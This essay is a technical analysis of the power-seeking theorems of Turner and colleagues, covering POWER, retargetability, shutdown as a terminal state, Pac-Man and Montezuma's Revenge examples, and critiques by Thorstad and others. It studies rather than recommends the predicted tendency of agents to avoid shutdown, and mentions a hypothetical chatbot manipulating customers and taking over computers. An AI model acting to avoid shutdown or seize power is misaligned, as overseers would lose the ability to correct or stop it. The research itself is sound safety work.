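The paper's four main results all require the larger set of options to *contain a copy* of the smaller one. This means that some relabelling of states turns every option in the smaller set into an option in the larger set. The relabelling may only swap states in pairs or leave them where they are.

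By Proposition 6.6, if one state's options contain a copy of another's undominated options, the first state has at least as much POWER as the second for most reward functions, at every discount rate. In the main example, swapping A with C and B with D turns both of A's options (staying, and alternating with B) into options at C. At C the agent can also move to D and stay there. A has no matching option, so the strictness condition holds too.

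Proposition 6.9 compares two actions at the same state. Suppose the options after the broader action contain a copy of the options after the narrower one. Then:

- The broader action seeks at least as much POWER for most reward functions, provided the agent can't return to its current state after taking the narrower action.
- The broader action is also optimal for at least as many reward functions, provided the agent can reach the states beyond the two actions only by taking one of those actions, or an equivalent one, at the current state. Otherwise a third route might lead to the same states, and swapping their rewards would change the value of that route as well.

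This holds at every discount rate, so it covers impatient agents. But the copy has to match step by step. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Turner called this "a pretty delicate graphical requirement" and gave an example that meets it. Before going shopping, someone can phone a friend either to ask for a lift or to end the friendship. If they end it, they can still do everything they could otherwise have done, except get the lift.

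The candy problem doesn't meet the requirement. An agent that takes the candy stays in one state from then on, whereas an agent that waits must first spend a step in the wait state. No relabelling turns one pattern into the other. The 65 per cent figure for γ = 0.9 came from a separate calculation, not from Proposition 6.9.

Theorem 6.13 is easier to apply because it involves only an agent's long-run behavior. It covers agents that maximize average reward per step, which the paper calls average-optimal. That average depends only on the proportion of time the agent spends in each state in the long run. Each possible set of proportions is called a *recurrent state distribution*. Staying with the candy forever is one, and splitting time equally between A and B is another.

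The theorem compares two sets of these long-run outcomes. It requires that the larger set contain a copy of the smaller one, and that no undominated outcome outside the two sets share a state with an outcome inside them. When both conditions hold, average-optimal policies end up in the larger set for at least as many reward functions as in the smaller set. The candy problem meets both conditions, since {chocolate, hug} contains a copy of {candy} and there are no other endings.

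Corollary 6.14 applies the theorem to a single state in which the agent can stay forever. If the agent can reach at least one other such state with certainty and stay there, then for most reward functions average-optimal policies end up somewhere other than the given state. If there is a third such state, the result is strict.

### Shutdown and Pac-Man

Modellers often represent shutdown as a terminal state. Corollary 6.14 then implies that average-optimal agents tend not to end up shut down if they can reach other states where they can stay.

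By itself, the corollary describes only where agents end up, not where they go on the way. Turner and colleagues give the example of a robot that can stand idle at any spot in a room. The corollary implies that the robot tends not to stay at one particular spot forever, but it may well cross that spot. Shutdown is different because an agent that enters it can't leave, so to end up elsewhere the agent has to avoid shutdown altogether.

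The corollary guarantees only that shutdown does not have a majority in any orbit. If the agent has many other places to stay, the margin against shutdown can be much larger, as in the example where the wait action led to ten endings.

The paper applies the corollary to Pac-Man, a video game in which ghosts chase the player through a maze. It keeps the game's dynamics but allows any reward function, not just the usual score. If a ghost catches Pac-Man, the game enters a terminal state that shows the final position. By staying alive, Pac-Man can reach thousands of other outcomes, including final positions on later levels. So for most reward functions, it is average-optimal not to walk into the ghost.

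This depends on what the final screen shows. On the AXRP podcast, Daniel Filan asked Turner what would happen if every game ended with the same screen. Turner conceded that average-optimal policies would then not necessarily tend towards staying alive, since dying early and dying late lead to the same screen. He agreed with Filan that such farsighted agents are a bad model in that case, because a smart agent wouldn't behave like that. Turner proposed using a discount rate slightly below 1, so that what happens before the end still counts. But Theorem 6.13 and its corollary then no longer apply directly, so the result would have to come from the stricter matching of Proposition 6.9 or a new argument.

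The same gap matters for real shutdown. The paper proves that POWER changes continuously with the discount rate, so an action that strictly seeks POWER at γ = 1 still does so when γ is close enough to 1. It leaves the question of which actions are *optimal* near γ = 1 to future work.

### When gaining POWER is a detour

Optimal policies don't necessarily seek POWER, even though POWER measures how well an optimal agent can do. On AXRP, Turner gave the example of someone who can teleport to every place on Earth but one. An upgrade would add the missing place and so increase the person's POWER, but getting it takes an extra step. Almost anyone would do better to skip the upgrade and go straight to the place they want.

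The paper's own counterexample has the same form. One move lets an agent reach three endings, and another lets it reach only two of them. With uniform rewards and γ = 1, the first move leads to a POWER of 3/4 and the second to 2/3. Yet the second is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, because the extra ending is the best only a third of the time. Turner and colleagues explain that POWER is an average, so a large benefit for a few goals can raise it, whereas optimality probability measures how many goals benefit.

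In an earlier counterexample, Turner used an agent that has little patience. It can go to a glade, where it must stay for ever, or to an oasis. From the oasis it has to go on to a rock, and from there it can settle in the mountains or in a house. The rewards are independent, and high rewards are more common than low ones: the chance that a reward is below *x* is *x*². Going to the glade is optimal when

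R(glade) ≥ (1 − γ) · R(oasis) + γ(1 − γ) · R(rock) + γ² · max(R(mountains), R(house)).

At γ = 0.12, POWER is about 0.68 at the oasis and 0.67 at the glade. Turner put the chance that the glade is optimal at about 91 per cent, but this must be a slip. The chance that R(glade) is below the right-hand side is the average of the square of that side, which is about 0.49, so the glade is optimal about 51 per cent of the time. No discount rate could give 91 per cent, because the right-hand side always averages at least 2/3. Its square therefore averages at least 4/9, and the chance that the glade is optimal can't exceed 5/9, or about 56 per cent.

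The example still works, because the move with less POWER is optimal slightly more often. That move leads to the glade, which offers one reward forever, while the other route offers a mixture of several. A single draw from this distribution is usually above the mean, because a few very low rewards pull the mean down. Mixing several draws brings the result closer to the mean.

POWER and optimality do go together at what the paper calls a fork in the road, where two actions lead to sets of long-run outcomes that have nothing in common, and one set contains a copy of the other. The action that leads to the larger set both seeks more POWER and is average-optimal for most reward functions. Shutdown is the clearest case, because an agent that has shut down can't reach the outcomes open to a running agent.

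### Reversible choices, a vase and a random ghost

Critics of the paper have argued in online discussions that forks like this are less common than its informal claims suggest. One of their counterexamples is a one-way street with five positions. At each position a car can stay forever or move on, and the last position represents shutdown. Suppose the car starts at the first position and maximizes average reward. With uniformly distributed rewards, staying keeps all five positions available and gives a POWER of 5/6, while moving on leaves four and gives 4/5. But the first position has the highest reward for only a fifth of reward functions, so for the other four fifths the car should move on and give up POWER.

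Turner replied that this is consistent with the theorems. The outcomes available after moving on are also available after staying, so the two sets overlap and there is no fork. The car also still avoids the last position under four fifths of reward functions. Turner accepted that the paper should have explained the condition more clearly, and the published version describes the fork.

Reversible actions cause a similar problem. If an agent can undo a move, it can reach the same long-run outcomes whether or not it makes the move, so neither choice gives it a larger set of outcomes. The paper also proves that if an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is close to zero for a patient agent. Theorem 6.13 is therefore of little use for predicting whether an agent will pick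 up a tool it could put down again, and is much better suited to choices that permanently close off some outcomes.

The dispute about a vase was harder to settle. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it removes options. A critic pointed out that many reward functions don't depend on the vase at all. Of those that do, each one that favours an intact vase has a counterpart that favours a broken one, formed by swapping the rewards of every intact state and its broken equivalent. Turner replied that the claim was only about breaking the vase *immediately*. A robot that leaves the vase intact can still break it later, but it can't repair a broken vase.

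Both points are correct for an average-optimal robot that can return to the vase at any time. Leaving the vase alone for now is optimal under every reward function, because a delay doesn't lower the robot's long-run average reward. Breaking it now is optimal only if the robot's best long-run outcome doesn't need an intact vase. So leaving it alone ranks higher under the paper's definition. But when both actions are optimal, the theorem doesn't determine which one the robot takes, so it gives no reason to expect the vase to survive. An impatient robot that prefers the vase broken should break it at once. Turner also acknowledged that the conditions of Proposition 6.9 may not hold, depending on the details of the room.

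The most serious objection is that a relabelling of states has to match probabilities exactly, and in a random environment it rarely will. Suppose one of Pac-Man's ghosts always moves at random. If Pac-Man walks into a ghost now, the game is certain to end with one particular screen. But if he stays alive, no policy can guarantee any particular final screen, because the screen includes the ghosts' positions. The outcomes open to a living Pac-Man then contain no copy of the outcome of dying now, so the corollary doesn't apply.

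Turner answered that the theorems should almost hold in environments that almost have the right symmetry. The paper acknowledges that "irregular stochasticity" can make Theorem 6.13's condition hard to satisfy, and it leaves "almost similar" sets of outcomes to future work.

In the candy problem, suppose an agent at wait gets the ending it chooses only 90 per cent of the time and otherwise gets the other one. No relabelling now turns the certain candy into either gamble. With uniform rewards, waiting is still optimal for a very patient agent 63 per cent of the time, compared with 67 per cent when it always gets the ending it chooses. The tendency to wait barely changes, as Turner expected.

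However, the claim about every orbit no longer holds. One counterexample is a reward function that gives 0 to one state and 1 to all the others. If the 0 is on candy, the agent should wait. If it is on chocolate or hug, waiting yields 0.9 on average and the candy yields 1, so the agent should take the candy. If it is on start or wait, the choice makes no difference. Taking the candy is therefore better for two reward functions in this orbit and waiting is better for one, and this would still be true if slips happened once in a million times. Without slips, waiting is better for one and taking the candy is better for none.

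When slips are rare, the amounts at stake in the orbits that flip are tiny, but an arbitrarily small amount of noise can still make the theorem's conclusion false. Applying the result to a noisy environment therefore requires giving up the claim about all reward functions and again assuming something about which ones are likely, an assumption the 2021 version had removed.

### What the proofs assume

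The theorems rest on these idealizations:

- The environment has finitely many states and actions.
- The agent always knows which state it is in. Most real tasks are only partly observable.
- The transition probabilities are fixed and depend only on the current state and action. Other agents can appear only as part of these fixed dynamics, and the paper does not prove that an agent's gain in POWER comes at their expense.
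- The agent follows an optimal policy, however hard that policy would be to find.
- The reward depends only on the current state, not on the action or on how the agent got there.
- The smaller set of options has an exact copy inside the larger one.
- For Theorem 6.13 and its corollary, the agent cares only about its average reward over an unlimited future.
- Every permutation of a reward function counts equally, including permutations that no designer would write down.

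Turner and colleagues acknowledge several of these. They note that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, so some members of an orbit are more likely than others. They also give an example to show how much the assumption of optimality can matter for POWER. An agent chooses between two rooms, each with an enormous number of buttons. In the first room, half the buttons lead to one ending and half to another. In the second, one button leads to a third ending, one to a fourth, and all the rest to a fifth.

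An optimal agent can choose among three endings in the second room and two in the first, so the second room has more POWER. But an agent that learns by pressing buttons at random would almost certainly never find the second room's two rare endings. That leaves it only one ending there, so the first room is better for that agent. The paper therefore defines a second version of POWER based on the policies an agent can actually find, but it proves its main theorems only for optimal policies. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) later extended the argument to other ways of making decisions, using a property they call retargetability.

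## Whether the result depends on optimality

If the results of the 2021 paper depended on optimality, they would tell us little about systems that make mistakes, and Rice's objection to models whose true parts depend on their false ones would apply. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) dropped optimality and looked for other conditions that could produce the same majorities. Their paper is in effect a robustness analysis of the 2021 results.

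An optimal agent can pick the best outcome available and bring about whichever outcome it picks. The 2022 paper shows that the result holds without the first ability, but most of its examples still rely on the second.

### Retargetability

Suppose Pac-Man's game has only three outcomes. If he goes left, a ghost kills him. If he goes right, he can get a cherry or an apple. An agent assigns the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in some order and picks the outcome with the highest utility.

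The utilities 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to death, the cherry and the apple in six ways. Death has the highest utility in two of them, (10, 5, 0) and (10, 0, 5), where the utilities are listed in that order. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry turns these into (5, 10, 0) and (0, 10, 5). Swapping the utilities of death and the apple turns the original two into (0, 5, 10) and (5, 0, 10). These four new assignments are all different, and Pac-Man survives under each, so he survives under four of the six assignments and dies under two.

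This argument requires the agent's choice to change when the utilities change, but the agent doesn't have to be a maximizer. Turner and Tadepalli call this property retargetability. Let θ be whatever setting controls a decision procedure, such as a utility function, and let *A* and *B* be two sets of outcomes. The procedure favours *B* under θ if it is more likely to pick an outcome in *B* than one in *A*. It is *simply retargetable* from *A* to *B* if a single permutation turns every setting under which it favours *A* into one under which it favours *B*.

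A procedure is *n-fold retargetable* from *A* to *B* if every orbit has *n* permutations that meet three conditions:

- Each permutation turns every setting that favours *A* into one that favours *B*.
- The new settings are all ones that the analysis allows. An analyst may exclude some settings, for example because no designer would use them.
- Two different permutations never produce the same new setting, even if they start from different old ones.

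By Theorem 3.6, if a procedure is *n*-fold retargetable from *A* to *B*, then in every orbit at least *n* times as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*.

The proof is a counting argument. Suppose that *k* settings in an orbit favour *A*. The first permutation turns them into *k* settings that favour *B*, which are all different because a permutation never sends two settings to the same place. The second permutation produces another *k*, and by the third condition none of these are among the first *k*. After all *n* permutations, at least *nk* settings favour *B*. In the Pac-Man example, *k* and *n* are both 2. For simple retargetability *n* is 1, so the proof only guarantees that at least as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*, as in the 2021 theorems.

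The new theorem also settles whether the majority grows with the number of options, which the 2021 paper left open. In that paper's main example, the agent can stay forever in the dead end or in any of three other states. The old corollary guaranteed that avoiding the dead end is average-optimal for at least half of every orbit, while the new version guarantees three quarters, counting ties. In *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, a doctoral dissertation that includes both papers, Turner (2022) summarizes this by saying that a greater proportion of settings lead to power-seeking as the power at stake increases. More exactly, the guaranteed minimum rises with the number of copies of the smaller set that fit inside the larger one.

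### Choosers that don't maximize

The same count works for some different ways of choosing. A minimizer picks the outcome with the lowest utility. A Boltzmann chooser picks each outcome with a probability proportional to the exponential of its utility, so it usually picks the best one. A satisficer picks at random among the outcomes whose utility reaches a threshold, here 3. A random chooser gives each outcome the same chance. The table shows how likely Pac-Man is to survive under each order of utilities, listed as before for death, cherry and apple.

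| Chooser | 10, 5, 0 | 10, 0, 5 | 5, 10, 0 | 0, 10, 5 | 0, 5, 10 | 5, 0, 10 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximizer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Minimizer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Boltzmann | 0.007 | 0.007 | 0.993 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 2/3 |
| Satisficer | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| Random | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Always death | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

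The maximizer, the minimizer and the Boltzmann chooser each favour survival under four orders and death under two. The satisficer favours survival under two orders and is evenly split under the other four. The paper's caption mistakenly states that two thirds of the orders strictly favour survival for this chooser too. The theorem still holds, because no order makes the satisficer favour death.

The first five choosers survive equally often on average because none of them responds to the names of outcomes. Swapping the utilities of death and the cherry also swaps their chances of being picked. Over all six orders, each of these choosers therefore picks each outcome a third of the time, and Pac-Man is alive in two of the three outcomes. So any chooser that always picks something and treats the names evenly will survive two thirds of the time on average, however good or bad its choices are.

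Turner and Tadepalli prove a general version of this. It covers every procedure whose choice depends only on the expected utilities of the available options, provided that the larger set contains *n* copies of the smaller one and that the relabellings leave the full set of options unchanged. That includes agents that draw a few options at random and take the best of them, and quantilizers, which pick at random from the top few per cent of options. The procedure may also favour the larger set, because the result only requires each copy to be at least as likely to be chosen as the original was, once the copy takes over the original's utilities.

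The theorem does not apply to the chooser that always picks death, because no permutation of the utilities changes what it does. But a chooser that always picks the cherry also ignores the utilities, and it counts as retargetable from death to survival. It never favours death, so there is no case to retarget and the definition holds trivially. The same is true of the random chooser. The term "retargetable" is therefore slightly misleading, since it covers procedures that nobody could redirect.

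### A learner with five actions

The choosers so far have known the utility of every outcome, but Turner and Tadepalli also consider a learner that has to find out. It faces a bandit problem with five actions, each with its own fixed reward. In each of 100 trials, it usually picks the action with the highest estimated reward, but with probability ε it explores by trying another. After training, it always picks the action with the highest estimate. They prove that this learner is four-fold retargetable from any one action to the other four.

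Their proof works by showing that the learner is nearly optimal. The rewards are fixed, so the learner only has to try the best action once. The chance that it never does is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰. With ε = 0.1 this is about 8 per cent, so the learner settles on the best action at least 92 per cent of the time, and swapping rewards redirects the learner much as it would a maximizer. But with ε = 0.01, the bound guarantees only a 22 per cent chance of success, which is too low for the argument.

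A symmetry argument shows that the learner doesn't need to be nearly optimal. Suppose that its estimates all start equal and that it breaks ties at random. Then it treats the five actions alike, however little it explores, and the result for even choosers applies directly. Even a learner that never explores, and sticks with the first action it tries, picks one of the other four actions four times out of five.

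A learner does need to explore if it starts with a bias. Suppose its estimate for the first action starts high and its estimates for the other four start far below any real reward. If it rarely explores, it will usually settle on the first action whatever the rewards are, and permuting them won't change that. Turner and Tadepalli allow any starting estimates, so their proof needs enough exploration to overcome the bias. They conjecture that, quite generally, a procedure that converges to one with the tendency will have the tendency itself after some finite time.

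### Leaving the first room

*Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game in which the player explores a temple full of traps. It is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. Turner and Tadepalli use it to ask whether an agent will leave the first room within 1,000 steps.

The paper first treats the screen at step 1,000 as the outcome and lets the reward function assign any number to each possible screen. An agent that leaves the room can reach far more screens than one that stays, since its score, items and final room can all vary. The appendix proves that, in every orbit, a reward-maximizing agent leaves under at least *n* times as many reward functions as it stays under. Here *n* is the number of screens that require leaving divided by the number that don't, rounded down. The paper doesn't count the screens, but it seems safe to assume that *n* is large.

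The second version is more realistic, because nobody would write a reward function that scores every screen separately. Its reward depends only on the keys, swords, torches and amulets the agent holds at the end, and a designer chooses a weight for each kind of item. An agent that stays in the first room can finish with a key or with nothing, while an agent that leaves can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's weight with another item's therefore gives a reason to leave, and the appendix derives a ratio of at least three to one for a maximizer.

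The last step of that proof covers only positive weights, and for those the swap isn't needed. In the paper, one of the inventories an agent can reach by leaving contains both a sword and a key. With positive weights, holding both is better than holding only the key. A maximizer that can get both would therefore leave under every positive weighting, because these functions give reward for collecting items and most of the items are elsewhere.

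For real learning algorithms, the paper gives semi-formal arguments instead of proofs. DQN, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm from 2015, scored zero on this game in published experiments, so it never picked up the first key. The weights assign reward only to items, so DQN receives no reward during training whatever the weights are. It therefore learns the same behaviour every time and never leaves the room. This argument is convincing, although it relies on scores from the standard game rather than training runs with different weights.

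Go-Explore, the algorithm that eventually solved the game, can find far more of the temple and remember how to return to the places it has found. Turner and Tadepalli argue that changing the weights would probably change which items it collects. This is plausible, but they report no proof or experiment. They also have to exclude the case where every weight is zero, because permuting zeros changes nothing and a learner without any reward tends to stay in the first room.

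DQN fails because it can't find the alternatives, so it never gets to choose between them. The same problem can arise with any reward that is hard to find. Any reasonable algorithm will learn to stay put if the agent gets a reward of 1 at the starting position and 0 everywhere else, but most algorithms will never discover that reward if the designer moves it to the end of the game. So an algorithm whose behavior doesn't depend on how outcomes are named can still fail to be retargetable, because some outcomes are much harder to learn to reach than others.

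Turner and Tadepalli suggest that better algorithms are generally more retargetable, because an algorithm is more useful if people can direct it at many tasks. They then predict that sufficiently advanced training will produce power-seeking. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, describes this prediction as a conjecture that goes well beyond the formal results.

### Actions and outcomes

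A procedure can be retargetable over its actions without being retargetable over the outcomes of those actions, and the two properties can lead to opposite predictions. At the start of *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent can go up, down, left or right, or jump. A procedure that treats these five actions evenly will tend not to choose down, because the other four are just as likely to be chosen. But suppose the agent will die unless it goes down. A procedure that treats outcomes evenly will then tend to choose down, because most outcomes require the agent to be alive.

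The difference can be very large over a long sequence of choices. Suppose a corridor has ten junctions, each with two turnings, one of which leads to a fatal ghost. Dying at each junction produces a different final screen, and getting through the corridor gives access to ninety more. An agent that picks one of the hundred screens at random and steers towards it gets through nine times out of ten, whereas an agent that picks its turnings at random gets through once in 1,024 attempts. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between driving to a randomly chosen destination and randomly turning the steering wheel.

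The coin-tossing learner from the candy problem treats candy and waiting alike, but not the three endings, so it takes the candy half the time instead of a third. With positive rewards, it never favours either action. It therefore satisfies the definition for every *n*, but the theorem then guarantees only that zero is at least *n* times zero.

Turner and Tadepalli consider retargetability over actions less worrying than retargetability over outcomes, and less useful in practice. That seems right, since people mostly want to direct a system towards results and leave the steps to it.

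### What the theorems isolate

The best candidate for the isolated factor has two parts. The agent can find and reach more outcomes on one side of a choice than on the other, and its procedure for picking among them responds evenly when the goals are relabelled. Neither part is enough alone. An agent that always picks death will do so even when more outcomes lie on the other side, and an agent whose procedure responds evenly has no tendency either way when each side has one outcome.

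This largely answers Rice's objection as it applies to optimality. The 2021 proofs assume exact optimality, but Turner and Tadepalli derived the result again from a weaker assumption, much as Sommerfeld did for Bohr's atom. Their random chooser picks a final screen without regard to reward, then follows a policy that reaches it. The result therefore allows an arbitrarily bad choice of screen but still assumes that the agent can reach the one it chooses.

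The general result about expected utility also requires exact symmetry. If an agent in the candy problem sometimes gets the wrong ending after waiting, even a perfect maximizer is no longer retargetable from candy to waiting, because near-ties between endings can reverse the count. But the 2022 definitions let the analyst exclude some reward functions, which can restore the result. If slips happen 10 per cent of the time, the analyst can keep only the reward functions for which the best ending beats the second best by more than a tenth of the gap between best and worst. A very patient agent then takes the candy only when candy is the best ending, so in every orbit of the three endings' rewards it waits for twice as many reward functions as it takes the candy. If slips happen once in a million times, the analyst has to exclude only the reward functions for which the best two endings differ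 by a millionth of that gap or less. The tendency to wait therefore survives a small amount of this kind of noise if near-ties are rare.

The factor's connection to pursuing goals is less clear. One of the paper's examples is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6 and picks death if the number is 1 and survival otherwise. It is retargetable, with a majority of five to one. So is a vending machine with one button for tea and five for coffee, but we wouldn't conclude that the machine seeks coffee. This example also shows that the theorem's majority is a majority of settings, not of outcomes. If the machine had five tea buttons and one coffee button, the majority would reverse, even if it stocked more kinds of coffee than tea. The number of outcomes matters only when the procedure responds to them evenly.

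The random chooser's tendency to survive doesn't come from valuing anything, so the theorems can't show that having goals makes a system seek power. In the Pac-Man and *Montezuma's Revenge* examples, the important factor is the chooser's ability to steer towards outcomes that are hard to reach. An agent with goals is one kind of system that might have this ability.

One could still doubt that the theorems isolate a cause, since the proofs only count settings. Thorstad distinguishes two ways to read a claim about "most" reward functions. On the internal reading, the claim describes how a particular agent will behave. But the agent acts on the reward function it has, or on its own uncertainty about rewards, and what it would have done under permuted rewards doesn't affect its choice. On the external reading, the claim is that designers or environments could easily have been different, and that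 the agent would then have learned something like the permuted rewards.

The external reading is more sensible, and under it the number of outcomes can be a cause. Suppose someone adds a third fruit to the Pac-Man game. An agent that likes death best still dies, unless it likes the new fruit more. Under an even spread of utility functions, the share that favours survival rises from two thirds to three quarters. If some real process picks utility functions fairly evenly, adding the fruit makes Pac-Man more likely to survive. If the designers always make death the best outcome, adding the fruit has no effect.

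The power-seeking theorems differ in an important way from Fisher's model of the sex ratio, in which natural selection acts on each parent's gain from producing the scarcer sex. When one option leads to more outcomes than another, that gives a particular agent no reason to choose it unless the agent wants one of those outcomes. The number of outcomes can affect which agents exist only if something selects the agents' goals, and the theorems don't describe that process.

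## Whether the result survives other ways of modelling goals and situations

The tendency to keep options open depends on how many outcomes lie on each side of a choice, and therefore on what counts as one outcome. Suppose the candy in the candy problem comes in a bag of ten identical pieces, and a modeller gives each piece its own state. A very patient agent now has twelve endings to choose from, and only two of them require waiting. If the observer draws a reward for each ending independently, waiting is optimal for a sixth of reward functions instead of two thirds, although only the description has changed. If the theorems isolate a real factor, there should be a way to tell which description is right.

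### Dreamland

Thorstad turns this problem into an objection. In the main example of the 2021 paper, an agent can go left, go right or shut down for good. Thorstad replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of states called Dreamland. The agent can move from any Dreamland state to any other in one step but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, its options contain a copy of the options on the left and a copy of the options on the right. Proposition 6.9 then implies that entering Dreamland is optimal for at least as many reward functions as going either way, at every discount rate. Each Dreamland state could stand for a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

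Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorems with two bad answers. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then designers can easily remove the danger by teaching their agents about Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would notice how alike the Dreamland states are and value them about equally, so Dreamland would be no more attractive than ordinary shutdown. But if a large network of states and a single state are interchangeable, we can't conclude much from a model that represents shutdown as a single state. Thorstad has some sympathy for this reply, but thinks it abandons the counting argument.

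The easy fix wouldn't work on an agent that already has a goal. An agent that wants only paperclips gains nothing by counting sheep, no matter how many there are. Dreamland would attract most agents only if the process that gave them their goals also gave them strong and varied preferences about sheep.

The other reply is better than Thorstad allows. It still counts outcomes, but treats them as distinct only if they differ in ways that might matter to the agent's goal. Dreamland then counts as one outcome, or perhaps a few. A running agent can probably reach many more, since the goals people give machines mostly concern the world outside the machine. This seems reasonable, but it is a claim about which goals machines will have, and no theorem about permuted rewards can establish it.

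### What fixes the states

Turner had already answered a version of this worry in *MDPs are not subjective*. The designers of a reinforcement learning system choose what the program receives as input and which actions it can output. If its next input depends only on its present input and its latest action, these choices and the environment together determine the MDP. Turner gives the example of claiming that being caught by the red ghost in Pac-Man is actually 5 googolplex different states, and replies that this is a factual claim about the program's inputs and is false. If it were true, optimal policies would tend to die immediately, because dying would make so many different endings available.

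So on Turner's view, if an agent receives a different input for each sheep, optimal policies may well enter Dreamland for most reward functions.

A forum commenter on the same essay, then titled *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, objected that Turner had only moved the arbitrary choice from the model to the interface. Someone could describe Pac-Man with three states: the start, death by the red ghost, and living happily ever after. Avoiding the ghost would then not be power-seeking. Turner answered that there need not be one correct interface. To predict what optimal policies will do, one takes the environment, considers the interfaces that designers might build, assigns each a distribution over reward functions, and applies the theorems. He thought it plausible that the choice of interface would rarely change the prediction much, but didn't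 claim to have shown it.

Turner is right that a particular program's inputs are a matter of fact, but they only limit which differences a goal defined over them *can* depend on. A robot's camera might distinguish billions of images of a room, while its goal depends only on whether the floor is clean.

### The blog that nobody reads

Turner's essay was a reply to a forum user called ofer, who had imagined a student recording every action in a blog that no one reads. If the state includes the contents of the blog, no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The environment becomes a tree in which every state branches into the same number of new ones. The possible futures then have the same structure from every state, so if rewards are independent draws from one distribution, every state has the same POWER. Since a modeller could add a blog to any environment, the theorems' conclusions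 appeared to depend on an arbitrary choice.

Suppose the agent in the candy problem presses one of two buttons at each of two steps. The first press either takes the candy or waits. After waiting, the second press chooses between chocolate and a hug, but after taking the candy, the second press has no effect. There are three endings and four possible records of button presses. If every record has its own independent reward, taking the candy is optimal for a very patient agent under half of reward functions, because two of the four records begin that way. If reward depends only on the ending, both presses after the candy lead to the same reward, and waiting is optimal for two thirds of reward functions, as before.

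Turner's answer about inputs applies here too, because the blog affects the model only if the agent receives it. But his second point seems more important. Adding a blog to the model doesn't change what any agent with an ordinary goal should do. It changes the result only when the modeller also draws rewards independently for every version of the blog, so that most goals are largely about blog entries.

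The argument also works only if the agent keeps adding to the record after it shuts down. Turner pointed out that security camera footage doesn't meet this condition, because a destroyed agent can no longer affect what the camera films. In the discussion of *MDP models are determined by the agent architecture and the environmental dynamics*, ofer agreed that where an agent can lose its ability to influence the environment, states that preserve that ability should generally have more POWER.

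Turner and ofer continued to disagree about a sales chatbot whose state is all the text in a conversation, including messages it writes after the customer has closed the window. Nothing that happens in the world limits what this chatbot can write next, so POWER is the same in every state. Turner concluded that there is no instrumental convergence in this model. This seemed wrong to ofer, because a sufficiently capable chatbot that wanted the customer's money might manipulate the customer, take over computers and prevent anyone from interfering. Turner replied that this example involved only one reward function, while instrumental convergence is about most reward functions.

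If every possible conversation gets its own reward, most goals are about strings of text and give no reason to take over anything. The theorem is correct for this range of goals, but nobody would build a sales chatbot to pursue goals like these, so they are a poor guide to how a chatbot that pursues money would behave.

### Rewards that depend on features

In practice, designers reward things like points or a solved Rubik's cube, not individual states. Turner therefore asked what happens when the reward depends only on certain features of a state, like the items in *Montezuma's Revenge*, and the permutations swap the weights of those features.

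One of his examples is a small grid where an agent starts in the middle and can move left or right. The left side has an empty square and a square with a triangle. The right side has an empty square, a square with a circle and a square with a star. The agent can stay in any square forever, and it maximizes its average reward per step. If each square can have any reward, the theorems guarantee that going right is optimal for at least half of every orbit, counting ties. Only one copy of the two squares on the left fits among the three on the right.

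Now suppose the reward depends only on the shape the agent is standing on, with a weight for each shape and nothing for an empty square. If the agent strictly prefers to go left, the triangle must have the highest weight. Swapping that weight with either the circle's or the star's gives the agent a reason to go right, so the guarantee rises to two thirds. Restricting what goals can depend on has made the tendency stronger, because empty squares can no longer have their own rewards.

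A different choice of features can remove the guarantee. Suppose the agent starts at (0, 0) and a square's reward is a weighted sum of its horizontal and vertical coordinates. Going left leads to (−1, 0) and (−1, −1), and going right leads to (1, 0) and (1, 1). If both weights are −1, the agent should go left, where it can get a reward of 2. Swapping two equal weights changes nothing, so this reward function is the only member of its orbit, and the whole orbit favours left. If both weights are 1, the orbit likewise has one member, which favours right.

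Adding more squares needn't make the agent more likely to go right. Suppose a hundred more squares lie between (1, 0) and (1, 1). A count of states would now strongly favour going right, but no square between those two can have a higher weighted sum of coordinates than both of them, so the new squares give the agent no new reason to go right. If each pair of weights is as likely as the same pair with both signs reversed, the agent still goes right only half the time.

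Turner's general condition is that relabelling states and then reading off their features must give the same result as reading off the features first and then relabelling the features. The triangle and the circle meet this condition, but the coordinates don't because swapping horizontal and vertical cannot turn left into right. The swapped weights must also describe a goal that someone might plausibly specify.

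In the extreme case, the reward depends only on whether the agent is alive or dead. Swapping the weights on these two outcomes reverses the agent's preference, so it prefers survival under as many weightings as it prefers death, even if there are a thousand times as many states in which it is alive.

Turner also considers an agent trained on the strategy game *StarCraft II*, with a reward that depends on the resources it holds at the end. If any resource has a positive weight, he expects the agent to gather resources and try to stay alive. If all the weights are negative, he expects it to get rid of its resources and not care whether it loses. Turner assumed a fixed opponent, and commenters pointed out that in a competitive version with large starting stocks, even an agent that wanted few resources might first cripple its opponent. These predictions come from reasoning about the game, not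 from training runs, but they show how much the agent's expected behaviour can depend on the sign of a weight.

### Gallow's random desires

Gallow assigns a number to each whole possible history of the world, or "world", instead of to each state. The number measures how well that world satisfies an agent's desires. Gallow calls desires randomly sampled if three conditions hold: the expected number is the same for every world, each world's number is as likely to be a given amount above that average as below it, and learning how much the agent likes some worlds reveals nothing about how much it likes others. Some of his results also assume that all the numbers come from the same normal distribution.

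Each world in Gallow's main results includes a record of what the agent does, so no two acts can lead to the same world. The agent can therefore care about an act as well as its results. For example, Gallow wants to allow that an agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer not to interrupt the calculation to disempower humanity.

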